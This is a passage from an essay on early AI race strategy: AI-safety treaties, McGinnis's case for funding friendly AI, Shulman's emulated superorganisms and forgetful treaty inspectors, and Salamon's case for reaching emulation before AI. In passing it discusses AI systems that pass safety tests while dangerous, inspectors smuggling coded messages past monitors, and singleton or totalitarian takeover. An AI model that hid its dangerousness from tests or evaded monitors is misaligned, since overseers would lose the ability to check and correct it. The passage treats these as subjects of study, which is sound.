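Their other suggestion was to use early AI systems for enforcement. If the first advanced systems caused no catastrophe and gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers could use them to impose safety rules on everyone and "go slow" from then on. (Shulman had suggested in 2010 that emulations might serve as inspectors.) This could make the later stages safer, but it could not prevent the race to the first systems, when developers would have the strongest reasons to hurry. It would also require everyone else to accept rules from powers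 they could no longer resist, which is close to the permanent monopoly that the same abstract describes as a danger.

Shulman and Armstrong made no recommendation on whether researchers should keep their results secret or whether armed forces should pay for the work, and they did not name an organization to run an agreement. They announced a game-theoretic model of the race, and a version of it appeared in 2013.

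### McGinnis's case for paying for safe AI

The year before, John McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, had used much the same facts about verification to argue against treaties altogether. His paper *Accelerating AI* was answering Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to abandon the technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis thought that if the United States did so alone, hostile states would only have more reason to continue. He thought a global agreement would fail, as nuclear disarmament had. Iran and North Korea showed how hard it was to persuade hostile states to give up nuclear weapons, and he considered even nuclear verification beyond the ability of international institutions.

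He expected AI to be much harder to control than nuclear weapons. There are relatively few ways to build a nuclear bomb but many possible routes to AI, with more still to be discovered. A bomb needs the resources of a state, but colleges did AI research, and he thought people could do it in a garage. A government would therefore struggle to enforce a ban on AI research even among its own citizens.

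Joy had suggested that scientists take something like the Hippocratic oath. McGinnis replied that many would refuse because they did not share Joy's forecast, and that governments would not let the others keep the oath when national defence was at stake. Industry would also pay well for the forbidden work. Even scientists who wanted to comply would often not know which discoveries would eventually advance AI. This last objection is particularly strong for emulation, since better brain imaging also has medical uses.

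He wanted the United States to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not use its autonomy to harm people, rather than regulate AI. He thought the government did not know enough to write rules for such a project, or even to define success clearly enough to offer a prize. But it could copy the National Institutes of Health, the American agency that funds medical research. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would choose projects that promised both to advance AI and to include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. He noted that the Singularity Institute also thought abandoning AI was impossible, but seemed to want the government to keep out. He thought friendly AI needed public money to get ahead of less friendly kinds.

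McGinnis also supported military work. He argued that an army of robots could use stun guns and other non-lethal weapons more often because it would have fewer soldiers to protect. He also argued that robotic weapons favoured the United States and other advanced countries, which he trusted more than their rivals to consider the dangers. He did not recommend a treaty or discuss whether grant-holders should publish their results.

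The plan has a practical advantage, because one country can begin it cheaply without waiting for an international agreement. But it does little about the arms race. A panel in Washington that can reject unsafe American projects cannot make Chinese ones safer, and every grant that advances AI gives other countries another reason to hurry. McGinnis's answer was that friendly AI with a head start could help find ways to prevent dangers from other kinds of AI. In effect, he shared the hope in Shulman and Armstrong's second suggestion, that careful people would develop the technology first and then restrain everyone else.

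McGinnis disagreed with Shulman and Armstrong mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe. All three rejected the idea that machines would rebel out of human-like resentment. McGinnis thought indifference to human welfare was a more likely fault, and that programmers could fix it by making the machine give weight to human values. Shulman and Armstrong thought a dangerous system might pass its tests, so programmers would not know whether the fix had worked. This possibility is a serious problem for the grant panels, which would have to judge safeguards that nobody could properly check.

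McGinnis's reassurance about AI mostly does not apply to emulations. He argued that humans put their own welfare first because evolution favoured animals that did, and that AI, with a different history, need not share the human desire to evade constraints and take power. An emulation, however, would be a copy of a brain that evolution had shaped. It would have whatever ambition and resentment the original person had, and might have better reasons to be resentful.

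### A wider range of regulation

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy collected many possibilities between a global ban and a grant programme in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey that first circulated in 2013 and later appeared in a journal as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015). ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can.) They divided the proposals into actions by society, constraints on a machine's behaviour, and safe internal design. Under regulation, they discussed review boards for research, public support for safe AGI, efforts to advance safer technologies ahead of more dangerous ones, and international mass surveillance. They treated outlawing AGI and restricting computer hardware as ways of relinquishing the technology. They generally favoured regulation, chiefly because an arms race looked like one of the worst outcomes, but were unsure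 which kind would work best.

These measures would reach different developers. A review board can stop a university laboratory that applies for permission, but a secret military project would never apply. Surveillance might find the secret project, but many people would think the loss of privacy worse than the risk. Restrictions on hardware would affect everyone who needs a lot of computing, including hospitals and weather forecasters. The choice of measure therefore depends largely on who is likely to build the machines.

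In January 2011, the Oxford institute asked people at its conference on machine intelligence how likely each kind of organisation was to be the first to develop human-level machine intelligence. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41 per cent. Respondents mostly favoured industry, academia and the military or government, with no statistically significant difference among the three, and generally gave lower chances to small groups, individuals and open-source projects. Those who gave open-source projects a better chance also tended to consider an extremely good outcome more likely.

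With so few replies, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the three had equal chances. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt", because the respondents had selected themselves and some had come in groups that probably shared opinions. The answers suggest that even people who had thought about the subject did not know whether to worry about governments, companies or universities. One participant observed that government and military AI draws on the other two, and Sandberg and Bostrom presumed that the state would quickly take over any breakthrough that looked strategically important.

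Respondents were just as divided about the technology. Of the 32 who answered, 8 thought the first human-level machine would be extremely close to biology, as an emulation is, 12 expected one substantially inspired by the brain, and 12 expected a completely artificial one. A treaty that covered only emulation would not have applied to the kinds of machine that three-quarters of them thought most likely.

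Tomasik also expected governments to end up in control, or at least in close partnership with companies. He saw three possible exceptions: the intelligence explosion might surprise everyone, the developers might stay hidden for long enough, or they might move to a country where nobody could take them over. He did not think government control was necessarily worse. A race among a dozen private developers might be harder to stop than one between states, and a government that understood the problem could at least impose a moratorium on its own companies. His proposed remedies included better verification, stronger international institutions and research on why arms races start. In the long run he preferred some form of global government.

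A friend of his objected that even discussing an arms race might start one, by persuading governments to take the technology seriously sooner. Hanson had made a similar complaint about Shulman in 2008. There was some reason to worry about how officers would react. Tomasik quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. Their consensus was that the American armed forces would not try to prevent human-level AI, because that would make it more likely that a foreign power would build it first.

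One conversation at a military academy is weak evidence of what a government would do, but a treaty would have to overcome the reasoning expressed there. Tomasik decided that publicity was probably safe on balance. Films had already made the basic idea familiar, and governments could not design inspections for a technology they did not understand. If they started decades in advance, they would also have time to negotiate before either side feared losing much ground. He thought that if talking about the race became too dangerous, people could still promote international cooperation without explaining why.

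## 2010: Copied minds as soldiers, regulators and treaty inspectors

Shulman and Armstrong feared that checking an AI treaty would take extremely intrusive monitoring. A year earlier, Shulman had described an emulation that could inspect a state's secret sites and then forget what it had seen, so that the state might be willing to admit it. The idea takes up one paragraph of his 2010 paper on superorganisms and depends on the rest of the paper. In January 2010, he had made the paper's argument about any intelligent software that people could copy cheaply, in an Oxford seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010). The paper applies that argument to emulations.

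### Why accepting deletion pays

Shulman thought education might bring larger gains than restarting a worker from its most productive moment, which raises output only once, because gains from education would accumulate. An owner could put thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different kinds of training, test them all, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest to free the hardware. Twenty rounds that each added 5 per cent would make the emulation more than two and a half times as productive. Some methods would work only on the individual they were developed on, so rivals could not borrow them, and a long line of related copies would increase its lead.

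All this requires copies that accept deletion instead of trying to escape. Shulman thought some people would accept it. He cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters is psychological continuity, not personal identity. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that he dies. Shulman noted that the survey did not ask about copies that exist side by side. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deleting a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. A developer would need only one productive person who accepts deletion, even if most philosophers disagreed.

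Deletion also limits changes in motives. Copies of one file begin with the same loyalties, but experience may change them. A copy that works only briefly before a fresh one replaces it has little time to change. The owner can test the file beforehand in staged situations and inspect the running software directly. Shulman concluded that any number of such copies could cooperate even where no law enforced their promises.

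In a competitive market, both traits would spread. Like Hanson, Shulman expected owners to make copies until an emulation's wage only just covered its hardware. If that wage is 11 a day, a lineage that gets 20 per cent more work from the same machine can pay up to 13.2 for it and outbid ordinary emulations, which can then no longer afford to run. Superorganisms would also have less trouble with piracy. A highly trained emulation is valuable and easy to copy, and self-interested copies might multiply until they had driven down their own wages. Members of a superorganism would refrain from this without a court to make them. For these reasons Shulman thought superorganisms could easily become the majority of emulations in an unregulated market.

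### Why one country's rules would erode

A government could forbid all this within its borders. Shulman suspected that it would need emulated police to enforce the ban, and that the police might themselves have to be a superorganism to keep their values stable. Competition from abroad was a larger problem. Drawing on Hanson's work, he thought an economy run by emulations might double every few weeks. At that rate, a country that grew modestly faster than its rivals would soon be more powerful.

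Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One bans deletion and its economy doubles every six weeks, while the other allows it and doubles every four. After a year, the second economy is twenty times the size of the first. At annual growth rates of 3 and 4.5 per cent, which have the same ratio, the gap would take about two centuries to get that large. Shulman thought other countries might abandon their rules to avoid falling behind. If they did not, the less regulated country might spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary, and with a large enough lead it could disarm everyone else.

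The argument depends heavily on the doubling time. If the stricter country's economy doubled every eighteen months and its rival's every twelve, the rival's would be only 26 per cent larger after a year, and the stricter country would have time to negotiate. The argument also depends on how much a ban on deletion slows growth, which Shulman did not estimate beyond his guess about saved states and short tasks.

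### A war that would not frighten the attacker

Shulman thought a society of superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. He imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. A 90 per cent chance of death should deter inhabitants who care about their own survival. A superorganism would see the same loss as ordinary deletion on a large scale. It could use what it captured to build new hardware and fill it from saved files. Doubling every four weeks, the surviving tenth would return to full strength in about thirteen weeks.

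This contrast is somewhat overstated. A self-concerned emulation might also keep a backup somewhere safe and regard being restored from it as survival, and then it would fear losing only a few days of memory. Human leaders have sometimes accepted millions of deaths other than their own. A superorganism would still have something to fear, since it would need to recover afterwards. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) said its military advantage depended on its being able to recover. They suggested that legal penalties for such groups might have to threaten the group's goals or the people who created it, because threats to individual members would not work.

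Two superorganisms facing each other would be worse off than the pair in Shulman's example. Neither could rely on the other's fear of losses, and whichever struck first would win. They would have a strong reason to agree on limits if each could see what the other was doing.

### Inspectors who forget

Shulman designed his inspectors for two states that distrust each other but want to restrict a dangerous technology. Each state's government is staffed by copies from its own superorganism. Every inspection team would include copies from both sides and run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering. All members could examine the sensor signals the team received. They would observe and test everyone in both countries for violations. Each member could independently alert the outside world, so the host's copy could not silence the visitor's. Messages would be public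 and too short to hide codes. The teams would also regularly return to their saved states, which would erase what they had learned.

Under this scheme, a state would trust its own copy rather than the other side's inspectors, because it had tested the copy's loyalties and the copy would not serve long enough to change them. The host would have less to fear from spying, because an emulated inspector, unlike a human one, would take home nothing it had learned, such as where a missile factory is vulnerable. Shulman's one exception was that the coalition could use the information to punish a violation.

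The restrictions support one another. If a team may send only "compliant" or "violation" each day, and a false alarm would start an inquiry, it has little means of sending a coded message. An inspector who tried to smuggle out a secret one letter at a time would forget which letter came next. But forgetting also makes inspection less effective, because a site could add a few machines every week without any inspector noticing the trend. To detect this, someone would have to keep records inside the protected program, and those records would be a target for theft.

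### A world government, good or bad

The coalition could grow, with each new member contributing copies to the teams and admitting the teams to its own territory. Shulman thought that enough members could form a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counted a democratic world republic as a singleton, as well as a world dictatorship, and allowed that a singleton could contain many independent groups with different aims. A bad singleton would be harder to escape than a bad state because it would have no better-run neighbours to attract its people or outperform it, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

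Within a single country, Shulman wrote, copies of one saved state could staff the whole army, bureaucracy and police, perhaps with as many copies as other residents. Such a government could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction, rules on copying emulations or a liberal democratic constitution, but it could also enforce permanent totalitarianism. The outcome depends on who chooses the saved state and who can later replace it. A dictator with emulations would need to find only one loyal officer to copy, rather than keep the loyalty of thousands of human officers.

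Shulman said more about this danger in a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, where he was discussing AI police and soldiers. He wanted rival political factions to audit the machines' motives together and approve them by a large majority. Election supervisors in the United States represent both parties for a similar reason. The machines would have to refuse orders to overthrow the constitution and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them to obey such orders. The joint teams in the 2010 paper protect one government from another, but the paper contains no such safeguard for the public.

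Shulman thought emulations would accept such close supervision because they would want to escape from competition. If a small gain in productivity lets one group expand enormously and falling behind means ruin, every group has to make risky changes to its own minds. Competition might continue in space, where settlers could use nearly all the resources they found to spread faster. Hanson had called this danger "burning the cosmic commons." Shulman found it plausible that emulations would try to set up a singleton before they dispersed, if they could.

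By then, however, competition might already have given them values that people would find inhuman. He therefore suggested that humanity might do best to make the early emulations benevolent "through careful selection, testing, and cultivation", so that the superorganisms and the singleton that grew from them stayed closer to human values. He did not say who should select the emulations or what tests they should use. He also did not recommend whether developers should keep their methods secret or whether armed forces should fund the work, and he presented the treaty as something emulations might arrange among themselves, not as a proposal for the governments of 2010. The advice would be hard to follow in a race, because careful selection takes time and a developer with a rival six months behind may not want to wait.

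### Hanson's reply

Hanson wrote regularly about the economics of emulation, and the reader who posted *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* on a forum was mystified that he had never mentioned the paper. Hanson answered in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He annoyed some readers by attributing the paper's conclusions partly to the Singularity Institute's "obsession with making a god to rule us all (well)". Most of the post is about costs.

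Hanson's broadest objection was that sharing values gets harder as groups get larger. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a large family or a species do, and the members of a team or a firm more closely than the citizens of a nation. He guessed that Shulman thought of values as a small file that could easily be installed everywhere, and replied that they may be impossible to separate from the rest of a mind. As different parts of a large system adapted to local conditions, their values might drift apart, and the differences could be hard to find and correct. But Shulman proposed copying the entire mind, not a separate file of values. No firm or species has ever been able to do that, so the historical pattern is a less reliable guide than Hanson suggested.

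Hanson's criticism is stronger when it concerns the drawbacks of copying entire minds. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central emulation, the group learns slowly. Copies that adapt to different jobs cannot easily merge what they have learned into one mind, and the emulation that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman had partly allowed for this by suggesting new saved states after a copy has learned something useful. But each new saved state is a slightly different person whose loyalties need testing again, and a superorganism with ten thousand templates begins to look like an ordinary large company. Hanson also argued that evolution has already fitted people to work in loyal teams, so pushing them further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

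He thought that property rights, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains more easily. An emulation could agree before its creation that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other groups from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights among copies of one person would take little extra effort. He concluded that Shulman had shown, at most, that organisations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours. In a note added later, he accepted that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a bit better.

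Hanson's alternative works best inside a country with courts. It is much less useful for the war example and the treaty, because no court has authority over two nuclear powers. A contract to die on schedule also needs someone to enforce it against a copy that has changed its mind. Shulman's case for superorganisms is therefore stronger for relations between states than for the labour market, where he had put most of his effort.

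One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that shared values are not enough, since a million copies who all put the individual first would make a poor superorganism. In the commenter's view, members must put the group's needs above their own lives but can differ about everything else, which agrees with Shulman's definition. Another reader thought that a coalition of superorganisms could not last unless each was loyal to the coalition. Shulman's proposal for inspectors addresses this objection, because it lets groups cooperate by checking on each other instead of sharing a loyalty.

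In a separate forum discussion, a reader doubted Hanson's claim that the parts of a large system would evolve independently, since they could quickly share what they knew. Hanson replied that he meant only that they would not be completely interdependent. The reader also thought that talk of ruthless competition belonged to the Cold War and that advanced groups would trade. Shulman referred him to the argument about the cosmic commons, which concerns resources that nobody owns yet. That answers only part of the objection, because groups with secure property might well prefer trade. The reader also expected something like a monopolies commission to break up any group that grew too large. Shulman answered that a commission able to do this to anyone would itself be a singleton. Asked why emulations would matter if other machines came first, Shulman said he thought emulation probably would not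 come first, and that the paper explored what would follow if it did.

### Who checks the housing

None of these critics examined the protected program in which the inspectors would live, although the treaty depends on it. Publishing the program's source code does not prove that the host's computer is running it, that the computer's chips contain nothing extra, or that its cameras show the real factory. If the host broke through the protections, it could cheat, and it would also have a copy of one of its rival's most trusted people, whom it could restart and question as often as it liked. If the rival's whole government came from the same lineage, the host could practise on the captured copy and learn how to deceive or manipulate all its members. Bostrom and Shulman recognised the general danger that experiments on exact copies could reveal weaknesses shared by the whole group.

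They also returned to the inspection scheme, citing the 2010 paper, and discussed "treaty bots", or artificial minds that enforce an agreement. Two rivals could build one together so that both understood how it worked, but this would fail if one side could hide a flaw from the other. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it, but this would fail if the less skilled side could not build a good enough one. They thought a government would find it easier to make enforcers for domestic use, where it could trust the people doing the work.

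Inspection by AI faces the same problem today. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it will work only if the systems are competent, trustworthy and hard for an adversary to subvert. Using human inspectors instead is also risky. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that people who enter a data centre to count its hardware could also learn about its security.

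### Agreeing before the inspectors exist

Shulman's scheme begins with two states that already have superorganisms, so it cannot restrain the race to build the first emulation. It would also be hard to set up immediately afterwards. In the example of the two growing economies, twelve weeks of negotiation would leave the faster one twice the size of the other, so its government might reasonably wait for better terms. Bostrom and Shulman thought AI would help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them, because some negotiations fail when each side threatens to walk away to get a larger share.

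States could sign a treaty before anyone had emulated a brain, while human inspectors could still watch the laboratories that scan brains. The treaty might require whoever succeeded first to emulate volunteers from the other countries, so that every party could send an emulation on the inspection teams. But these emulations would run on the leader's software. A country that had never built an emulation would have no good way to tell whether its inspector was a faithful copy or one the leader had altered to report compliance.

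## 2009 to 2012: Would reaching emulation before AI make the race safer?

Shulman's inspectors would have to be emulations, and he doubted that emulation would arrive before other kinds of machine intelligence. He and Salamon still wanted to know whether people would be safer if it did, and whether anyone should therefore try to speed it up. Most people around the Singularity Institute thought people would be safer if emulation came first, but participants in a two-day workshop in 2011 tentatively concluded against trying to speed it up.

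In a talk she prepared with Shulman, Salamon named four stable outcomes for the world: human extinction, totalitarianism, a controlled intelligence explosion and an uncontrolled one. She thought neither the present world nor a world with emulations was stable, so she treated emulation as a stage on the way to one of the four. She thought passing through this stage would probably improve the chance of a good outcome, partly for reasons concerning races.

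### Four thousand years of safety work

Salamon took her example of a lead from the nuclear race, in which the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If a developer with the same lead got emulation first and had enough hardware to run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures before the rival caught up, compared with four for human researchers. At a hundred times human speed, which she also mentioned, they would have 400.

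Shulman and Armstrong used similar reasoning to explain why an AI race would be so dangerous. Salamon pointed out that a leader so far ahead could also be careful without losing its lead. Her figure depends on several conditions, but she stated only the one about hardware in the talk.

An emulation running at a thousand times human speed needs about as much computing as a thousand emulations at normal speed. A team of a hundred such researchers would need as much computing as 100,000 emulations at normal speed. If the hardware for each normal-speed emulation costs $1 million, the team's hardware costs $100 billion. If the neuroscience arrives eleven years after hardware reaches that price, as in the earlier example of a hardware surplus, the team's hardware costs $100 million. Even then, buying more computers may not be enough to reach that speed, because the parts of a brain exchange signals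 constantly and delays between machines would limit how fast one emulation could run.

Rivals also have to stay behind on every route. If a spy copies the software after two months, the leader gets 167 subjective years instead of 4,000. If another laboratory is a year away from building dangerous AI from scratch, the leader gets at most 1,000, even if its competitors in emulation are much further behind.

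The safety work must also consist almost entirely of thinking. Suppose a share *f* of the work, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, takes as long for fast researchers as for slow ones. If the researchers think *s* times faster than a human, a four-year lead gives them this many years' worth of ordinary progress:

4 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

| Share of the work that cannot go faster | Years of progress at 100 times human speed | Years of progress at 1,000 times |
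|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 364 | 2,001 |
| 1 per cent | 201 | 364 |
| 10 per cent | 37 | 40 |

If a tenth of the work has to wait for the outside world, the lead is worth about forty years. That is still far better than four, but the extra hardware for the higher speed is mostly wasted. Proving that a particular design is safe would belong near the top of the table, whereas testing how a large AI system behaves would probably belong near the bottom, because the system has to run on computers that are no faster than before.

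Finally, the leader has to choose caution. The same 4,000 years would be just as useful for designing weapons or for building an AI with no safety measures. Outside supervision would also be difficult. If a minister takes a week to consider a request, researchers running at a thousand times human speed wait 19 years for the answer. They could pause, which would use up some of the lead, or act without the minister's approval.

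### What people at the 2009 workshop hoped for

The Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of machine intelligence, met in New York in October 2009. *Singularity Summit* (Jata, 2009) contains an attendee's notes on Sandberg's talk there about the emulation roadmap. The informal poll that Salamon later cited took place at a smaller workshop after the conference. Nearly everyone hoped emulation would come before general AI, including Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had spent much of the previous year disagreeing. The exceptions were people who were trying to build general AI but not working on how to make it safe.

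One forum reader got the impression that the vote came mainly from fear of a sudden AI takeover rather than great confidence in emulation. Voters could have had that preference without knowing much about either technology.

Participants also disagreed about which technology would come first. One argued that the two depended on partly separate inputs and that progress in AI was harder to predict, so AI had a substantial chance of arriving either before or after emulation. If AI came first, there would be less time to prepare, and research on its safety would be extremely valuable. If emulation came first, the best opportunity might be to shape its arrival so that governments became better at solving shared problems, such as regulating dangerous AI work. Another forum reader thought AI would almost certainly come first, because any computer powerful enough to run a human emulation would also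 let AI researchers test a great many designs by trial and error, and anyone who understood the brain well enough to copy it would have learned a lot about how to build a mind.

A third reader imagined how emulation might still arrive before AI. In this scenario, a laboratory emulates the brain of a small mammal, weighing about a gram, at a thousandth of its natural speed. Emulating a human brain at full speed would need roughly a million times as much computing. If programmers could not make the software more efficient, they would have to wait for hardware to improve a millionfold, which would take about 22 years on the faster of the roadmap's trends. AI researchers could use the neuroscience in the meantime. But if the software could become much more efficient, armed forces that had seen the demonstration might spend billions and reach human emulation in a few years. Emulation would then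 come first through the kind of military crash programme that Miller had feared in 2008, which would be unlikely to allow 4,000 years of careful work.

### Salamon's three mechanisms

In June 2011 the organisers of a conference on general AI posted the abstract in which Salamon cited the poll. The abstract listed three ways emulations could make later AI safer.

Developers could use what psychologists already know about people, choose candidates for emulation in advance, and design institutions in which each emulation would best serve its own interests by behaving well. They could not prepare in the same way for an unfamiliar kind of mind. In the talk, Salamon also compared a system of repeatedly tested copies in carefully limited roles to the panopticon, a prison design in which a guard might be watching any inmate at any moment. She acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out.

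This is probably the strongest of the three, because it offers some safety even to a leader with no hardware surplus. It also has an obvious weakness. Psychologists have studied people who sleep, grow old and exist one at a time, and their findings may not hold for a person who wakes up as the four-hundredth copy of himself. (Shulman's superorganisms depend on people who would take this calmly.)

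Second, emulations could run fast and in large numbers, which would make it easier to monitor less humanlike AI. An emulated supervisor running at a thousand times human speed would have nearly three years of experienced time to follow what an AI did in a day. But this advantage lasts only while the AI runs more slowly than its supervisors, and the AI's owner could give the same hardware to the AI instead. More time would also not help much if the supervisors could not understand what they were looking at.

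Armstrong shared the hope that emulations could keep pace with an AI, and thought that success with emulation would make safe AI far easier. He also suggested that a programmer could instruct an AI to do whatever a particular emulation would tell it to do after a thousand subjective years of thought. Programmers would then not have to write down a complete definition of human values, which is one of the main difficulties in designing a safe AI. They would instead have to choose whom to emulate and make sure that person would still be sane after a thousand years of thought.

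Salamon's last mechanism was that fast emulations would have more time to think per unit of computing, which would favour theoretical understanding over brute force. In the talk she also suggested, more speculatively, that emulations might live indefinitely and so take a longer view, and that having lived through one enormous technological change, they might take warnings about the next one more seriously. She did not recommend a treaty or take a position on military funding or secrecy in either the talk or the abstract.

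### The brain-like AI that might arrive first

Salamon was least sure that anyone could make emulation arrive before AI. She thought hardware, one of emulation's three main inputs, was hard to influence. The second, brain imaging, could be automated, and some efforts were already succeeding. The third, computational neuroscience, which turns the images into a working model, seemed the most likely bottleneck, so extra money would probably help most there. But she did not know whether the money would help emulation more than it would help neuromorphic AI, which draws on the same research.

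Neuromorphic AI has an advantage in this competition because its developers can stop at the first few brain mechanisms that turn out to be useful and don't have to scan anybody, while copying a person requires getting nearly every relevant part of the brain right. A grant meant to bring emulation forward by ten years might bring neuromorphic AI forward by fifteen. Psychologists would know little about the resulting machine, so the first of Salamon's mechanisms would no longer apply.

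The participants in the 2011 workshop thought that neuromorphic AI was likely to come before emulation. A reader on the forum thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* could not see why. He wrote that a designer of neuromorphic AI who had working models of neurons would be about as far from the goal as a designer of ordinary AI who has transistors. Someone pointed out in reply that evolution has already shaped neurons, unlike transistors, into parts for building intelligence, and that the brain is a finished example of how to put those parts together. Researchers could also probably simulate the brain's simpler subsystems long before they could simulate the whole.

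The objection is persuasive, but Armstrong reported that the people who knew the most neurobiology generally thought it would be hard to get neuromorphic AI out of a partial emulation, while those who knew the least thought it would be easiest. Experts may underestimate what an engineer can do with a rough idea, since they know everything the idea leaves out. Still, the objection would be more convincing if the pattern were reversed.

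The plans of the European Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 and was the largest in the area, gave these worries some support. The project listed brain-like computing and "brain-enabled robots" among its expected benefits, rather than faithful copies of people, and a forum reader noticed that its website did not describe any plan for scanning an individual.

Later writers mostly kept the objection. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared the safety of emulation, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI, which is designed from the ground up. Building on Bostrom's work, he considered neuromorphic AI messier than de novo AI and therefore harder to align with human aims. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can reach whole emulations without first producing partial ones, which would give AI developers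 dangerous capabilities. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* reports that people concerned with AI risk have traditionally regarded emulation before AI as desirable but unrealistic, because the attempt would teach researchers how the brain learns and somebody would use that knowledge to build AI first. As its title suggests, it nevertheless favours connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring.

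Salamon's plan has another problem, unrelated to neuromorphic AI. Her 4,000 years require a large hardware surplus, and funding faster neuroscience would shrink that surplus. On the roadmap's faster trend, finishing the neuroscience eleven years sooner would leave the first emulators with a thousandth of the computing power for the same money. Funding that made emulation more likely to come first could therefore remove the main benefit she expected from it.

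### The 2011 workshop

The institute held another workshop after the 2011 Summit and published a short report on it in 2012. Most of the institute's people and a few others discussed emulation for more than ten hours. The organisers asked participants for their probabilities and combined the answers, a method called expert elicitation. None of the participants appears to have been an academic neuroscientist, which matters a good deal because the main disagreement is over how easily brain research turns into AI.

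The participants estimated the chance of a "win", roughly a good long-term outcome for humanity, depending on which technology came first. They put the chance at about 14 per cent if de novo AI came first, whether or not its makers had designed it to be safe. A reader who quoted this figure on the forum thought the chance was much lower. He wondered whether the group had counted partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe with pleasure and nothing else. If the participants had different outcomes in mind, the average of their estimates would not mean very much. The report also acknowledged many shortcomings in the design.

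Besides comparing the chances of a win, the group considered timelines, which it treated as the most important tiebreaker. Work on emulation would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and this seemed to lower the chance of a win. The group's "current collective best guess" was therefore that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation.

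This does not contradict the 2009 poll, because the two groups were answering different questions. Shulman had warned in a forum discussion against confusing the risk if emulation comes first with the effect of trying to make it come first. A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. It uses the workshop's 14 per cent for de novo AI and assumes that the chance of a win is 30 per cent if emulation comes first and 8 per cent if neuromorphic AI does.

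| What comes first | Chance of a win | Probability without extra funding | Probability with extra funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | 14% | 60% | 45% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 8% | 30% | 40% |
| Emulation | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Overall chance of a win | | 13.8% | 14.0% |

Emulation is more than twice as safe as anything else in this example, and the funding raises its chance of coming first by half. But the overall chance of a win hardly changes, because the funding helps neuromorphic AI even more. If the funding also brings everything forward by a few years, and the lost time reduces each chance of a win by a twentieth, the overall chance falls from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent and the funding does harm. Someone who accepts all these numbers could therefore hope that emulation comes first and still oppose funding it.

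The advice depends on its tiebreaker, which in turn depends on what people would do with the extra years. If safety research is growing faster than research on AI itself, delay helps. If hardware is accumulating while few people work on safety, delay may only make the eventual change more sudden. Opinion in Oxford and California leaned in opposite directions. When asked later, Armstrong agreed that the conflicting views at the Future of Humanity Institute amounted to a weak consensus in favour of emulation. By May 2014 a manager there was describing a widespread consensus for slowing all artificial intelligence, and said that people at the institute thought emulations could be less safe than AI designed on mathematical principles.

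### Slowing some research and not the rest

One reader of the report, Wei Dai, noticed that the argument about timelines also applied to de novo AI. If bringing superintelligence closer is bad, he asked, shouldn't humanity avoid accelerating that too? A member of the institute agreed and referred him to *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a book chapter that Muehlhauser and Salamon published in 2012. The chapter recommends "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing work that reduces risk faster than work that increases it. For AI, this means that safety research should advance faster than capabilities research.

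Under this rule, nobody has to be for or against emulation as a whole. The institute already wanted to speed up some topics within de novo AI, such as decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Dai asked whether some topics within emulation might also be worth speeding up, and the institute's member agreed that the workshop's conclusion did not rule out such topics.

Dai then listed three options he thought remained: favouring emulation over neuromorphic AI by choosing the research that helped neuromorphic AI least, favouring safe AI over AI in general, or trying to make human researchers more intelligent. He was pessimistic about the second. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unsafe AI as much as safe AI. The only topics he could see that clearly favoured safety were ethics and the philosophy of how philosophy makes progress, and he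 thought money would not speed those up much. He guessed that there were more topics that favoured emulation over neuromorphic AI, though he admitted he knew less about emulation.

The rule is hard to apply. A better microscope seems a good candidate, since copying a brain faithfully requires a very detailed scan, while finding a useful learning rule may not. But interpreting the scans requires computational neuroscience, which neuromorphic AI can also use.

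In December 2011 Hanson took a similar approach in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* but reached nearly the opposite advice. He weighed seven considerations and gave most weight to two. The first was that a richer civilisation is harder to wipe out, and emulations would make it richer sooner and would survive biological disasters especially well. The second was that civilisation would be especially vulnerable to collapse or a seizure of power while emulations were first arriving, and this change would be least disruptive if computing power matured last. He therefore most favoured hurrying the modelling of brain cells, favoured hurrying scanning less strongly, and weakly favoured delaying computing.

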